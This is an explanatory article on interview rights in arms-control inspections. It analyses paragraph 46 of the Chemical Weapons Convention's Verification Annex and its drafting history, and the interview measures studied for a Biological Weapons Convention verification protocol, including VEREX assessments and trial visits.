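# Interview rights in Chemical Weapons Convention inspections and the draft Biological Weapons Convention protocol

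## How arms inspections work and where interviews fit

In an arms control inspection, officials of an international body visit a site in a member state to check whether that state is complying with a treaty. The inspectors look at buildings and equipment, read records, collect samples and question the people who work there. Interview rights are the treaty clauses that determine whom the inspectors may question, on what subjects, and how far the inspected government may control the conversation.

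Negotiators wrote detailed clauses on interview rights for two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapon. The clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force. States drafted longer clauses for a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001, then abandoned them.

### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, the older of the two treaties, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the introductory booklet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological or toxin weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, puts the membership at 189 states. The treaty has no inspectors and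 no international organisation to implement it. The support unit, which has four posts in Geneva, supports meetings and the annual exchange of information between governments. A member that suspects another of a breach can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Talks on adding an inspection system ended in 2001, when the United States said it could not support any outcome, according to the BWPP's *Compliance and verification* (2023). The convention still lacks formal verification arrangements, according to CBW Events (2026).

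The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Under the treaty text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own along with the plants that made them. The OPCW, in The Hague, checks that members comply, and its Technical Secretariat employs full-time inspectors.

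Many inspections are routine visits to chemical companies that have broken no rule. The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in large quantities. Governments declare the sites that handle them, and inspectors check the declarations. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, where it suspects another member has broken the treaty. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect inspectors, gives the notice periods and time limits. According to the guide, no state had yet requested a challenge inspection.

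| Inspection | Minimum notice | Longest duration, unless extended |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | no fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 plant site | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 and other chemical plant sites | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country | 84 hours |

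### One inspection, from notice to report

Part II of the convention's Verification Annex sets out the general rules, and the text is available in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. An inspection begins when the OPCW's Director-General notifies the "inspected State Party", the state whose territory or facility the team will visit. "Host" here means that state, although the treaty uses "Host State" only for a country where another country's facility is located. The notice gives the site, the inspectors' names and the airport or other point of entry, and the host must acknowledge it within one hour.

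Officials meet the team on arrival. In Britain they open the inspection mandate, the written instructions that set out what the team may look for, and check the inspectors' passports and equipment against the paperwork. The host must help the team reach the site within 12 hours. There, facility representatives brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The inspectors usually know little about the plant's processes beforehand, so the company's account shapes their first questions.

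Once the inspection starts, Part II gives the team "unimpeded access" to the site and lets the inspectors choose what to inspect. Host representatives may accompany them but may not delay them. Rules for particular kinds of site can narrow these rights. At the lowest-risk chemical plants, the host may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through managed access, a set of negotiated limits on what inspectors see. The UK government tells companies to expect requests to visit control rooms, laboratories, waste treatment plants, warehouses, medical rooms and security offices.

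Inspectors may interview facility staff with a host representative present, and the host may object to questions it considers irrelevant. Much of the discussion is less formal, as plant and laboratory managers explain their work during the tour. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) refers separately to "formal interviews". If something at the site remains ambiguous, inspectors request clarification through the host's representative, as the treaty requires, so the official answer comes from the government even if an employee knows more.

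Inspectors check records next, or at the same time. The basic method is a material balance, in which opening inventory plus the amount produced should equal transfers plus closing inventory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons Learned from Industry Inspections* sets this out for American firms. A plant that began the year with 10 tonnes of a chemical, made 50 and shipped 45 should have 15 left. If it has only 13, somebody has to account for the other two. There may be an innocent explanation, such as waste, reblending or residue left in drums, and a member of staff usually supplies it.

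Sampling is rarer. Site staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the inspection team analyses them on site if it can. If a sample has to be sent elsewhere, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW analyse it.

At the end of an inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the host state and the site's managers, and hands them over in writing within 24 hours. The host's representative countersigns to acknowledge having seen them. In Britain, the company and the government read a draft first and can suggest amendments. The inspectors have 10 days to complete the final report, which must keep to facts relevant to compliance and describe how well the host cooperated. The host can attach comments before the report goes to the Director-General. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the host for clarification. If that doesn't resolve them, they go to the Executive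 Council, the group of member states that oversees the OPCW's work.

### The parties and what they want

Inspectors want facts that will withstand later scrutiny. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reported on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries talked through a hypothetical challenge inspection. The experts expected note-takers to accompany the sub-teams that dealt with the host, because the inspection team would have to prove to the Executive Council and the accusing state that it had been thorough.

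The UK authority lists four aims for the host government: to meet the inspectors' legitimate requirements promptly, to keep disruption low, to protect company information, and to see that the team "stays within the boundaries of the Convention". The first and last can conflict when an inspector asks a question near the edge of the mandate, and the same official who wants the inspection to go smoothly must then decide whether to object. A government that has broken the treaty also wants to hide the violation, and its officials have the same procedural rights as those of any other government.

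The facility operator wants a short visit and wants to protect its trade secrets, but it also has legal duties. A British company can be prosecuted if it fails to keep adequate records or allow sufficient access. In the United States, an operator may refuse consent, but the government's host team then seeks an administrative warrant, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

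The employee has the least say. Under the US regulations, an owner, operator, occupant or agent who consents to a routine inspection also consents to interviews with facility personnel. The official guides describe staff mainly as people who should be available and well informed. Employees presumably want to keep their jobs and avoid blame for a discrepancy or for accidentally revealing something confidential. An employee who knows of a violation is in a harder position, because the government official sitting in on the interview may represent the violator.

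### What an interview can add

The convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and held in types and quantities that fit that use. A sample can show that a chemical is present, and a ledger can show how much the plant made, but neither directly shows what the chemical was for. Inspectors can infer purpose from quantities and equipment, and they can also ask the plant manager who ordered the batch, what the customer wanted and why production moved to the night shift.

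Tucker's workshop participants expected the team leader to ask for an organisation chart on arrival and use it to pick plant managers, research managers and operating managers for interview. Two sub-teams would then conduct interviews in parallel. The Technical Secretariat preferred not to hand over questions in advance, and the inspectors would ask their prepared questions first, then unscripted ones.

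The other inspection methods also have limits, which makes a good interview answer more valuable. The Secretariat estimated that in the 84 hours of a challenge inspection, a team could collect and analyse on site no more than two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. The analysis uses "blinding" software to protect company secrets. At its strictest setting, the software reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without identifying it. Record audits are better at producing leads, but a lead is often just an odd log book entry that needs explaining.

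The workshop participants doubted that staff would disclose much in formal interviews, where the stakes are high, and thought they might be more forthcoming in an informal setting. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, drawing on trial inspections at British government sites, advised teams to seek evidence corroborating whatever the host told them. On this view, interviews are mostly useful for deciding where to look next. UN guidance for a different task, investigating alleged use of weapons, rests on the same assumption. UNODA's *Interviewing of witnesses/victims* advises investigators to stay open to unexpected information and to follow it up with further questions.

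### Why hosts want limits

Chemical plants and military laboratories may hide things that have nothing to do with banned weapons, such as a novel process that a competitor would like to copy or defence secrets that the treaty does not cover. The host can protect objects and papers by covering equipment, logging off computers, blacking out lines in a document or planning a route that avoids a sensitive room. An employee's answer is harder to control because it cannot be withdrawn once spoken.

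Hosts therefore prepare their staff for interviews. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that all facility personnel should know which information is sensitive and "provide consistent responses" to the inspectors. This advice is reasonable for a firm with trade secrets, but it makes interviews less useful as an independent check, because inspectors learn most from separate accounts that nobody has coordinated beforehand.

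Another fear is that inspectors, or the state behind a challenge, will use the visit to gather intelligence. A British mock inspection shows that this fear has some basis. The accusing state may send an observer with the inspection team, and in this exercise the person playing the observer carried a list of intelligence to collect. The host side responded by confining the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the host of concealing essential information. Tucker concluded that heavy-handed restriction can backfire, although the host had been right to suspect the observer.

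### Six questions to ask of any interview clause

Interview clauses differ mainly in how they answer six questions.

1. Whom may inspectors question? A right to interview "facility personnel" does not obviously reach former employees, suppliers or ministry officials. It also depends on who turns up. In the workshop's fictional scenario the host sends every worker home for the whole inspection, leaves only the manager on site, and explains that this will give the inspectors better access.

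2. Whose consent does an interview need? It could be the state's, the operator's or the employee's own. A clause may require one of these and leave the others to national law.

3. Who is in the room? Besides the host representative there may be a company manager, a lawyer or an interpreter. The chemical convention makes the host responsible for providing or arranging interpretation. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors had Spanish but none had Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

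4. What may inspectors ask? The inspection mandate sets an outer limit, and a clause may add a test of relevance. Somebody then has to decide whether a disputed question passes the test.

5. What follows a refusal? The host might have to answer in writing, or the team might simply note the refusal in its report. Withheld records can have heavier consequences: the UK government warns companies that they may lead to a formal "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the host is not complying.

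6. Who receives the record? Under the chemical convention the host can ask for copies of the information gathered about its facilities, so an employee has to assume that the government may read the answers. UNODA's guidance for alleged-use investigations has the team record every interview and tell the people it questions that it will treat what they say as confidential.

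## The interview clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed in 1992

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one general clause on interviews, paragraph 46 in Part II of the Verification Annex. It applies to every kind of inspection unless a special rule for that kind differs. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site has five sentences, which amount to the following:

1. Inspectors may interview any facility personnel, with representatives of the host present, to establish relevant facts.
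2. Inspectors may request only information that the inspection needs, and the host must supply it.
3. The host may object to questions put to staff that are "deemed not relevant to the inspection".
4. If the team leader disputes the objection and states why the question is relevant, the question goes in writing to the host, and the host replies.
5. The team may note in its report any refusal to permit an interview or an answer, together with the host's explanation.

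### Who answers and who listens

Part II does not define "facility personnel". The word "any" lets inspectors choose whom to ask for, whether a process operator or the plant manager. The word "facility" is more restrictive, and leaves it unclear whether contractors, former employees and ministry officials are covered. Part II also does not oblige the host to bring a particular employee to the site or to keep the staff there during the inspection. Part XI gives a separate right to interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff after an alleged chemical attack.

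Under paragraph 41, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors if the host requests it, and under paragraph 49 they may observe all verification activities. The host can waive both rights. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an American government commentary that predates the treaty's entry into force, predicts that some routine inspections of chemical companies will go ahead without escorts. Paragraph 46 is stricter because it gives inspectors the right to interview people only in the presence of host representatives. Read literally, it lets an unescorted inspector chat with plant operators but gives no right to interview them until an official arrives.

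Part II has no rules on how the official should behave during the interview. It does not forbid the official from taking notes, advising the employee or answering first. The main restraint is a proviso in paragraph 41 that the escort must not delay or hinder the team.

Under paragraph 26, the host may also provide the interpreter, at the OPCW's expense. Part II does not prevent the team from bringing its own linguist, which would be sensible wherever an exact answer matters.

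The stated purpose of an interview, "establishing relevant facts", matches paragraph 62, which limits the final report to facts relevant to compliance. An inspector can ask an operator what a reactor made in March, but would find it harder to justify asking whether she thinks her employer is honest.

### What inspectors may ask

Paragraph 39 requires the team to keep strictly to the inspection mandate, and paragraph 46 limits its requests to information necessary for the inspection. The treaty's confidentiality annex prohibits inspectors from recording information that they collect incidentally and that is unrelated to compliance. If an operator answering a question about solvents mentions that the next building makes missile parts, the inspector must leave that out of the notes.

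In return, the host state must provide the necessary information on request. Only the state has this duty, and paragraph 46 places no obligation on the employee.

The right to object that a question is irrelevant also belongs to the state. An employee or company lawyer who dislikes a question can only try to persuade the official sitting beside them to object. For documents, paragraph 47 lets inspectors examine the records "they deem relevant", so inspectors decide whether a log book is relevant, even though the host can still object to a question about it.

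At plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, though, inspectors have a stronger right to interviews than to records. The special rules in Part VIII let them see records only if the team and the host agree that this would help. Part VIII sets no such condition for interviews, so paragraph 46 applies in full, and a team that cannot see the records can still ask to interview the person who keeps them.

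### How the written reply procedure removes the witness

Suppose an inspector asks a shift supervisor why the plant ran a certain reactor at night in March. The host representative objects that staffing is not relevant, and the team leader explains why it is, perhaps because the night runs do not match the declared production. Under paragraph 46, the team must then put the question in writing to the inspected State Party "for reply". The state answers instead of the supervisor, even though the supervisor was there in March and the state's officials probably were not.

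The host may well consult the supervisor and pass on the answer faithfully, but paragraph 46 doesn't require it to. The reply need not identify who supplied the facts, and the inspectors gain no right to question the supervisor about it. Nobody rules on the disagreement. A team leader who states why the question is relevant is entitled to an answer from the state, but not from the supervisor. A host could in principle object to every awkward question and have its officials answer in place of the witness. The immediate consequence would be an unfavourable passage in the inspection report.

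Paragraph 46 also sets no deadline for the reply. Paragraph 51, by contrast, requires the host's representative to provide the necessary clarification of ambiguities that arise on site during the inspection itself. A Schedule 3 inspection normally lasts 24 hours, so a written reply under paragraph 46 might arrive after the team has left, though perhaps within the ten days it has to finish its report. A team leader whose question has met an objection might get a faster answer by presenting it as a request for clarification under paragraph 51, though the answer would still come from the host.

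The procedure has a reasonable justification. The convention binds states, and a written reply commits a government to a statement. If the statement later proves false, the government cannot easily blame a confused employee. The inspectors also get exact wording to compare with the records. But they lose the chance to ask a follow-up question and to hear an account that the government has not edited, which are two of the main reasons to interview an employee.

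### When the host refuses

The team "may note" a refusal, so reporting one is optional, but according to the American commentary, inspectors will almost certainly do so. In the commentary's reading, individual staff are not absolutely required to answer, which preserves the US Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. The state must still provide the necessary information, and if it does not require or allow staff to answer, "for whatever reason", the inspectors will probably record this.

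Paragraph 46 covers a host government's refusal to permit an interview or allow an answer, so it does not fit well when an employee simply declines to speak. However, paragraph 62 requires the report to describe how the host cooperated, and inspectors could mention the employee's silence there. An employee's lawful silence can therefore count against the government's record of cooperation, which gives the government a motive to pressure the employee.

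The host also receives interview material. Under paragraph 60, the team gives the host its preliminary findings and copies of the written information it intends to take away. Paragraph 11 makes the team's own papers inviolable, so officials may not seize an inspector's notebook. It is less clear whether they can demand a copy of the interview notes in it, but paragraph 50 is broad enough to support the request because it entitles the host to copies of the information gathered about its facilities.

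Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations to the final report, and the host may add written comments. An interviewed employee has no equivalent right to correct a misquoted answer. The managers responsible for the site attend the closing meeting, but Part II does not provide for other interviewees to attend.

Under paragraphs 64 and 65, poor cooperation alone requires the Director-General to ask the host for clarification. The Director-General must inform the Executive Council only if uncertainties persist or the facts suggest a breach. The Director-General therefore has to report a blocked interview to the Council only if it leaves a real gap in the evidence.

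According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW must send reports of challenge inspections to all member states, but does not have to do so for routine inspections. A refusal is therefore more embarrassing in a challenge inspection.

### What the clause leaves out

Part II gives inspectors no right to a private interview. Paragraph 46 requires host representatives to be present, and paragraph 49 would let them observe even without that requirement. A representative may choose to leave the room, but the inspectors cannot insist on it.

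The treaty also does not require inspectors to get the employee's consent, and it gives the employee no right to decline, bring a lawyer or choose who else attends. National law has to settle these points, as the American rule on owners' consent partly does.

Employees also have no duty to answer. Paragraphs 46 and 51 oblige only the state or its representative to supply information. The treaty neither requires nor forbids a government to create a duty for employees to answer in its own law.

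The most serious gap is the lack of protection from reprisal. Part II has six paragraphs on privileges and immunities, which cover inspectors, their assistants and the observer in a challenge inspection, but not the people they question. The confidentiality annex does not fill this gap, because it protects information mainly for the sake of states. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General believes that disclosure could damage that state or the mechanisms for implementing the treaty. Harm to the person interviewed is not one of the grounds. Confidentiality would also give that person limited protection from the host government, because its official heard the answer.

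Under paragraph 42, the Technical Secretariat works out detailed procedures in an inspection manual. The manual could deal with note-taking or with interviewing employees one at a time, but it could not remove the host's right to be present, because that right is in the treaty.

### Interviews in a challenge inspection

Part X of the Verification Annex adds rules for challenge inspections, which prevail over the general rules wherever the two differ (Part II, paragraph 66). Part X has no interview clause, but under its paragraph 47 the team and the host negotiate the extent of access, the "particular inspection activities" and the information that the host will provide.

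In the American reading, this allows the host to negotiate restrictions on interviews with personnel. According to the commentary, a special rule prevails whenever it differs from the general rule, even if the two do not conflict. The American reading seems the better one because an interview is plainly an inspection activity, although one could argue that paragraph 46 still applies in full because paragraph 47 mentions sampling by name and leaves out interviews. Oddly, inspectors therefore have a firmer right to question staff on a routine visit than at a site where another government suspects a violation.

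Part X also requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional obligations on property and searches. The host may take measures to protect national security, but it may not use these measures or its constitutional obligations to conceal a breach. If it gives less than full access to places, activities or information, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. For example, a host that won't let inspectors question a weapons designer might offer them the designer's laboratory notebooks or an interview with a colleague who can explain the project.

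Managed access is better suited to objects than to interviews. Part X lists seven examples of protective measures, none of which concerns what an employee may say. The list is open-ended, so a host could still propose a measure for interviews, such as excluding certain topics, and the team would have to consider it.

The range of permitted questions is also narrower. The team may use only the methods necessary to clarify the concern in the accusing state's request, and may neither seek nor document information clearly unrelated to it. Because relevance is judged against the request, one that names a single building and a single chemical gives a host representative more grounds for objecting than one that describes a suspicion in general terms.

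The timetable gives a host time to prepare its staff. At a declared facility, the team should reach the perimeter within 24 hours of entering the country and get access after a briefing of at most three hours. At other sites, the two sides may argue over the perimeter, and the host has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to provide access. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the host can have up to five days between being notified and the first possible interview inside the site.

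People may leave the site in the meantime. The team can log and photograph exits and search some vehicles, but Part X exempts departing personnel and their private cars from inspection. At the opening briefing, the host must tell the team which facility personnel are available, but it does not have to make anyone available.

Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. An objection to a question therefore hinders the team more than it would on a longer visit, because the team leader has to argue for the question, write it out and wait for an answer in the same hours the team needs for the rest of the inspection. The team must also prepare a plan of its activities and show it to the host's representatives, which gives officials some warning of any interviews it lists.

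No national of the accusing state or the host may serve on the inspection team, so the accusing state's observer is its only direct link to the questioning. Part X gives the observer no right to attend interviews or ask questions, and the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. The observer can recommend questions to the inspectors, who take them into account as far as they think appropriate. The team must keep the observer informed of its conduct and findings, and the observer may contact the accusing state's embassy throughout. An employee's answer could therefore reach a hostile government during the inspection, which gives the host a further reason to restrict what staff say.

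Refusals matter more in the inspection report, where the inspectors must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this enabled them to fulfil their mandate. The team sends a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of its return, and the Director-General promptly forwards it to both states and the Executive Council. The host sees a draft of the final report and may identify confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat adopts the host's proposed changes where possible but makes the final decision.

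### How the wording developed

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, negotiated the treaty. The Conference's draft of February 1989 stated the interview right in three words, "interview facility personnel", in a list of the team's powers during a challenge inspection. The list also included access to the site, samples, documents and photographs. The draft's rules for routine inspections of chemical plants covered access, instruments and sampling but included no right to interview.

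Many of the related provisions already existed. Rules from the 1987 session required inspectors to keep to their mandate and request only necessary information, which states had to provide. They also let the host state accompany the inspectors, who had to report on its cooperation. Unresolved doubts went to the Executive Council. The duty to arrange interpretation for interviews dates from the 1988 session. Delegates at that session also envisaged that the Director-General would keep a list of support staff, including interpreters, for challenge inspections. A footnote suggested that the Secretariat should arrange interpreters for national languages where possible.

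According to footnotes to the 1989 draft, some delegations wanted to settle other issues before discussing access and documents. The line on interviews has no such footnote, although a general note said that all these rules needed further work. Another footnote anticipated the difficulty over relevance, noting that the restriction to relevant facts would depend largely on how specific the accusing state's request was.

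The clause had its present form by the summer of 1992. On 22 June, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, who chaired the committee negotiating the treaty, issued a revised text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The clause is paragraph 46 in both this draft and the treaty, and its wording is the same.

| | Draft of February 1989 | Draft of June 1992 and treaty |
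|---|---|---|
| Inspections covered | challenge inspections | all, unless a special rule differs |
| People covered | "facility personnel" | "any facility personnel" |
| Host official | may accompany the team at all times | has to be present at the interview |
| Relevance objection | none | yes |
| Written reply procedure | none | yes |
| Refusals | general report on cooperation | team may also note each refusal and the explanation |

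Inspectors gained the right to conduct interviews in ordinary inspections and an express power to report refusals, while host governments gained the right to attend interviews and a way to stop an employee from answering a question. Governments appear to have accepted interviews at thousands of commercial plants in exchange for this control. That is an inference from the wording, and the negotiators may have added these provisions separately.

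The drafts do not show who asked for what. The 1989 footnotes attribute their reservations to "a view", without naming the delegation that held it. For 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists the papers states submitted. Von Wagner circulated a first version of his text on 18 May and a second revision on 10 August. Between those dates, fourteen states, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, jointly proposed amendments to the June draft, and Russia, Cuba and Peru each filed their own. The list gives only the papers' titles, none of which mentions interviews.

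These records therefore do not show which states wanted stronger or weaker interview rights. If any of the July amendments concerned paragraph 46, it failed, because the June wording is in force. Since then, the OPCW lists substantive changes to Parts V and VI of the Verification Annex and to the schedule of the most dangerous chemicals, but none to Part II.

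## Biological weapons: expert studies and trial visits, 1991 to 1994

While diplomats in Geneva were finishing the chemical treaty, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to study whether inspections could work for biological weapons too. In September 1991, a conference reviewing the convention set up a group of government experts, open to every member state, to examine possible verification methods "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group was known as VEREX, short for "verification experts". Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired its four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993.

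The experts had no authority to design an inspection system. They identified 21 possible measures, ranging from satellite surveillance to medical examinations, and assessed each for the information it would yield, its cost and its effect on legitimate work. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) lists interviewing as one of the 21.

### Why biology looked harder to inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine company may lawfully hold the same organism and use the same machines as a weapons plant. The experts listed the equipment that inspectors should look for, including fermenters for growing microbes, separators for concentrating them and freeze dryers for preserving them, but noted that most of it had civilian uses. Even a large store of live agents could have a peaceful use, such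 as controlling insect pests.

Safety equipment was also an uncertain sign of whether a plant was producing biological weapons. A plant without high-level containment could still produce deadly viruses, though dangerously, and not every country required such containment. UN inspectors in Iraq met this problem in the same years. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, wrote that they had to learn how Iraq handled pathogens before they could judge what its laboratories were doing, because Iraqi practice differed from what British and American inspectors knew at home.

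Quantities were harder to deal with, because the material balance chemical inspectors rely on works poorly for living organisms. Microbes multiply, so a state can destroy nearly its whole stock, keep one vial and regrow the rest later. A missing vial is easy to overlook and may matter as much as missing tonnes of a chemical.

VEREX considered two ways of deciding what quantity of an agent was too much. One was to calculate the quantity an army would need, but this depended on the assumed attack, and advances in biotechnology had made the figures from old weapons programmes out of date. The other was to find out how much of each agent the world produced for legitimate purposes and use that as the baseline. For an agent with no commercial production, such as smallpox virus, states might set a limit for research. The experts did not agree on any figures, and they adopted a paper that described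 agreed lists of agents and quantities as difficult to construct at that stage.

Laboratory tests alone were not conclusive. Inspectors could carry only a limited number of assays to a site, so they needed some idea of which organism to look for. An organism found outside the fence might occur naturally in the region, and an air sample would show only what was in the air when it was taken.

These difficulties made interviews seem more valuable. An inspector who has found a fermenter still needs to know what the plant grew in it and for whom. Britain argued in a 1995 working paper, quoted by Pearson, that "bean counting" of dual-use agents and equipment would not strengthen the convention, and that inspectors would have to judge whether the information they received was consistent and plausible. Staff would supply much of that information. The comparison with other treaties was still an issue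 decades later, when BWPP reported that delegations had warned against "cut and paste" borrowing from the chemical and nuclear regimes.

### India's proposal for interviews

At the first VEREX session, India proposed unusually strong inspection powers. Its working paper of 9 April 1992, which Pearson quotes, would have allowed unannounced visits to any production or research site, declared or undeclared, with access to every part of it. The inspectors would decide how many visits to make, and they "may also interview any of the workers in the establishment".

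"Any of the workers" resembles the "any facility personnel" of the chemical treaty, whose interview clause reached its final form within the next three months. The quoted passages of the Indian paper, however, do not require a host representative to attend or allow the host to object to a question. An unsatisfactory answer could also be a finding in its own right, because the team could report "inconsistency or ambiguity of replies received" instead of compliance, incomplete compliance or non-compliance. Under paragraph 46 of the chemical treaty, the team may note that the host refused an answer, but the clause has no separate category for inconsistent or ambiguous answers.

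India's paper did not settle whether such visits would be routine or would follow an accusation. VEREX studied the techniques that inspectors might use and left that question to later negotiators.

### How the experts assessed interviewing

A rapporteur, A. A. Mohammadi, drafted the assessment of interviewing, which the group discussed and adopted by consensus. The first version, from late 1992, defined interviewing as a form of fact-finding with a site's personnel, meant to give "preliminary information" about the nature, scale and scope of the work and the site's overall function. The mid-1993 evaluation dropped the word "preliminary" but otherwise kept nearly the same definition.

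The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts thought that staff could tell inspectors about:

- the purpose of the site, its sources of money and whether soldiers or civilians ran it
- its links with military centres
- locked or hidden rooms, and who could enter them
- security measures applied to staff
- the specialities of the scientists and whether they could publish their findings
- raw materials stored in amounts that did not fit the declared work

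Few of these questions are directly about weapons. A technician may not know what happens behind a locked door, but she can say that she is not allowed through it. A scientist can say that his employer forbids him to publish, even if he doesn't know why. Inspectors could compare such answers with the site's declared purpose. If a vaccine laboratory had military funding and a publication ban, they would at least have reason to ask more questions.

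The experts acknowledged that managers and staff might give false information, refuse to cooperate or have been trained to evade questions. Honest answers could also mislead, because a weapons programme might operate under a peaceful cover and hide its vital part from everyone except a few senior officials. Ordinary employees would then sincerely describe the cover story. The evaluation concluded that ordinary personnel usually had no access to information about prohibited work.

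A serious objection to relying on interviews is that the people who know most about a secret programme also have the most reason to lie about it, while those with the least reason to lie may know little. The experts' answer was to question both managers and staff, because they expected this to give more precise information. They did not explain how inspectors should choose between conflicting accounts.

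The 1992 assessment listed "punitive measures against the interviewee" among the factors limiting what interviews could achieve. The experts treated such reprisals as a reason to expect little from interviews and, like the drafters of the chemical treaty, proposed no protection for employees. The assessment also stated that nobody could force staff into an interview conducted like a trial, which might cause panic. This comes close to giving employees a right to decline, but it could also mean only that inspectors should avoid an aggressive manner.

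Much would depend on the interviewer, who would need technical knowledge, information gathered by other methods and the ability to encourage people to answer. The experts asked for proper and impartial interpretation. Recording devices would preserve the conversation but might also inhibit it. The experts were inconsistent about cost. They praised interviewing as cheap because it needs no special technology, but also warned that it "could be costly", presumably because trained experts and interpreters are expensive.

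Neither version of the assessment discussed whether a host representative should sit in on interviews, even though negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had just made that a condition of every interview. The experts mentioned only that interviewers would need to coordinate with the site's manager to limit disruption and that commercial secrets could leak.

The experts thought interviewing might reveal some part of a prohibited activity, but they rated its ability to resolve doubts about compliance as "low". They concluded that no measure on their list, including interviewing, could reliably separate permitted from prohibited work without support from other measures.

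### Combining interviews with other methods

The experts ranked the methods that should accompany interviews. They put other on-site inspection techniques first, then states' declarations about their facilities, then exchange visits between scientists. The on-site techniques were record audits, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, sampling and medical examination.

Most of these methods had a weakness that a member of staff might help with:

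| Method | Weakness the experts noted | What staff might add |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | unlikely to reveal equipment that the site has removed | what stood in an empty room, and when it left |
| Identification of key equipment | most of it has peaceful uses | what the plant last made with it |
| Auditing | a site may keep a false set of records | whether the entries match work that people remember |
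| Sampling | results may be ambiguous, and inspectors need an idea of what to look for | which organisms the site handled, and where |

The experts developed the combination in the last row themselves. They expected interviews, together with visual inspection, equipment checks and auditing, to help the team find the best places to sample, so that it would need fewer samples. They also expected the combined methods to provide better information and a better chance of telling permitted from prohibited work, with little additional manpower. However, they saw a greater risk of losing confidential information. A competitor who learns about a machine, a log book entry and an operator's explanation of both may be able to reconstruct a process that none of the three would reveal separately.

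Auditing was perhaps the measure that best complemented interviewing. The experts valued examining records on site because records link people, activities and facilities, and they thought a facility was unlikely to carry out permitted work without leaving records. An inspector can take a date from a log book, ask the person on duty what happened that day and then check the answer against the stores ledger. To hide a violation, a facility would have to keep its records and the accounts of several employees consistent.

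VEREX also considered questioning people who did not work at the site, which the general interview clause of the chemical treaty does not clearly provide for. Under a separate measure, off-site observation, observers would watch a facility from outside and interview local officials and residents. They might ask about traffic to and from the site, immunisation programmes, environmental damage or why people had moved away. The experts thought this could yield a good deal of information about local diseases and epidemics, at lower cost and with less intrusion than an on-site inspection. But it might alarm employees and neighbours, and it would not show whether the facility was making a weapon.

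### Trial inspections

Three governments tested inspection methods at working sites while VEREX was meeting. The Netherlands and Canada held a joint trial at a large vaccine facility, and Britain ran a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, a small plant used to develop production processes. They described their experiences to the other delegations at an informal meeting in 1993.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts recorded the three governments' report that the access they had given had not compromised commercial confidentiality. This countered industry's most common objection to inspections, but other delegations did not consider the question settled. The group noted in its summary that protecting company secrets needed more work before there could be consensus. The summary includes no team sizes, durations or account of what staff told the inspectors, so it provides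 no evidence that interviews added anything to the other methods.

Even a full account of the interviews would have been of limited use for judging whether interviews could detect deception. The host governments wanted the trials to succeed and the sites were presumably doing lawful work, so staff had little reason to lie. Such trials can show whether inspectors ask sensible questions and whether a company can answer them safely. Britain continued with a programme of practice compliance inspections and submitted a three-page summary to a conference of the convention's members on 20 September 1994, according to the UN's catalogue entry (1994).

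### The American, British and Russian visits

In 1992 Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive biological weapons programme after joining the convention. That September, separately from VEREX, the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement intended to settle doubts about whether the programme had ended. It provided for visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping. American and British teams would visit Russia first, and Russian teams would then make comparable visits to the other two countries.

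These were broad powers, but the interview right was three words in a list, as in the 1989 draft of the chemical treaty. The statement did not specify who would be in the room, what would happen if an official objected to a question, or whether the taping covered interviews. It made the visits subject to protection for proprietary information, under principles that the three governments still had to agree on.

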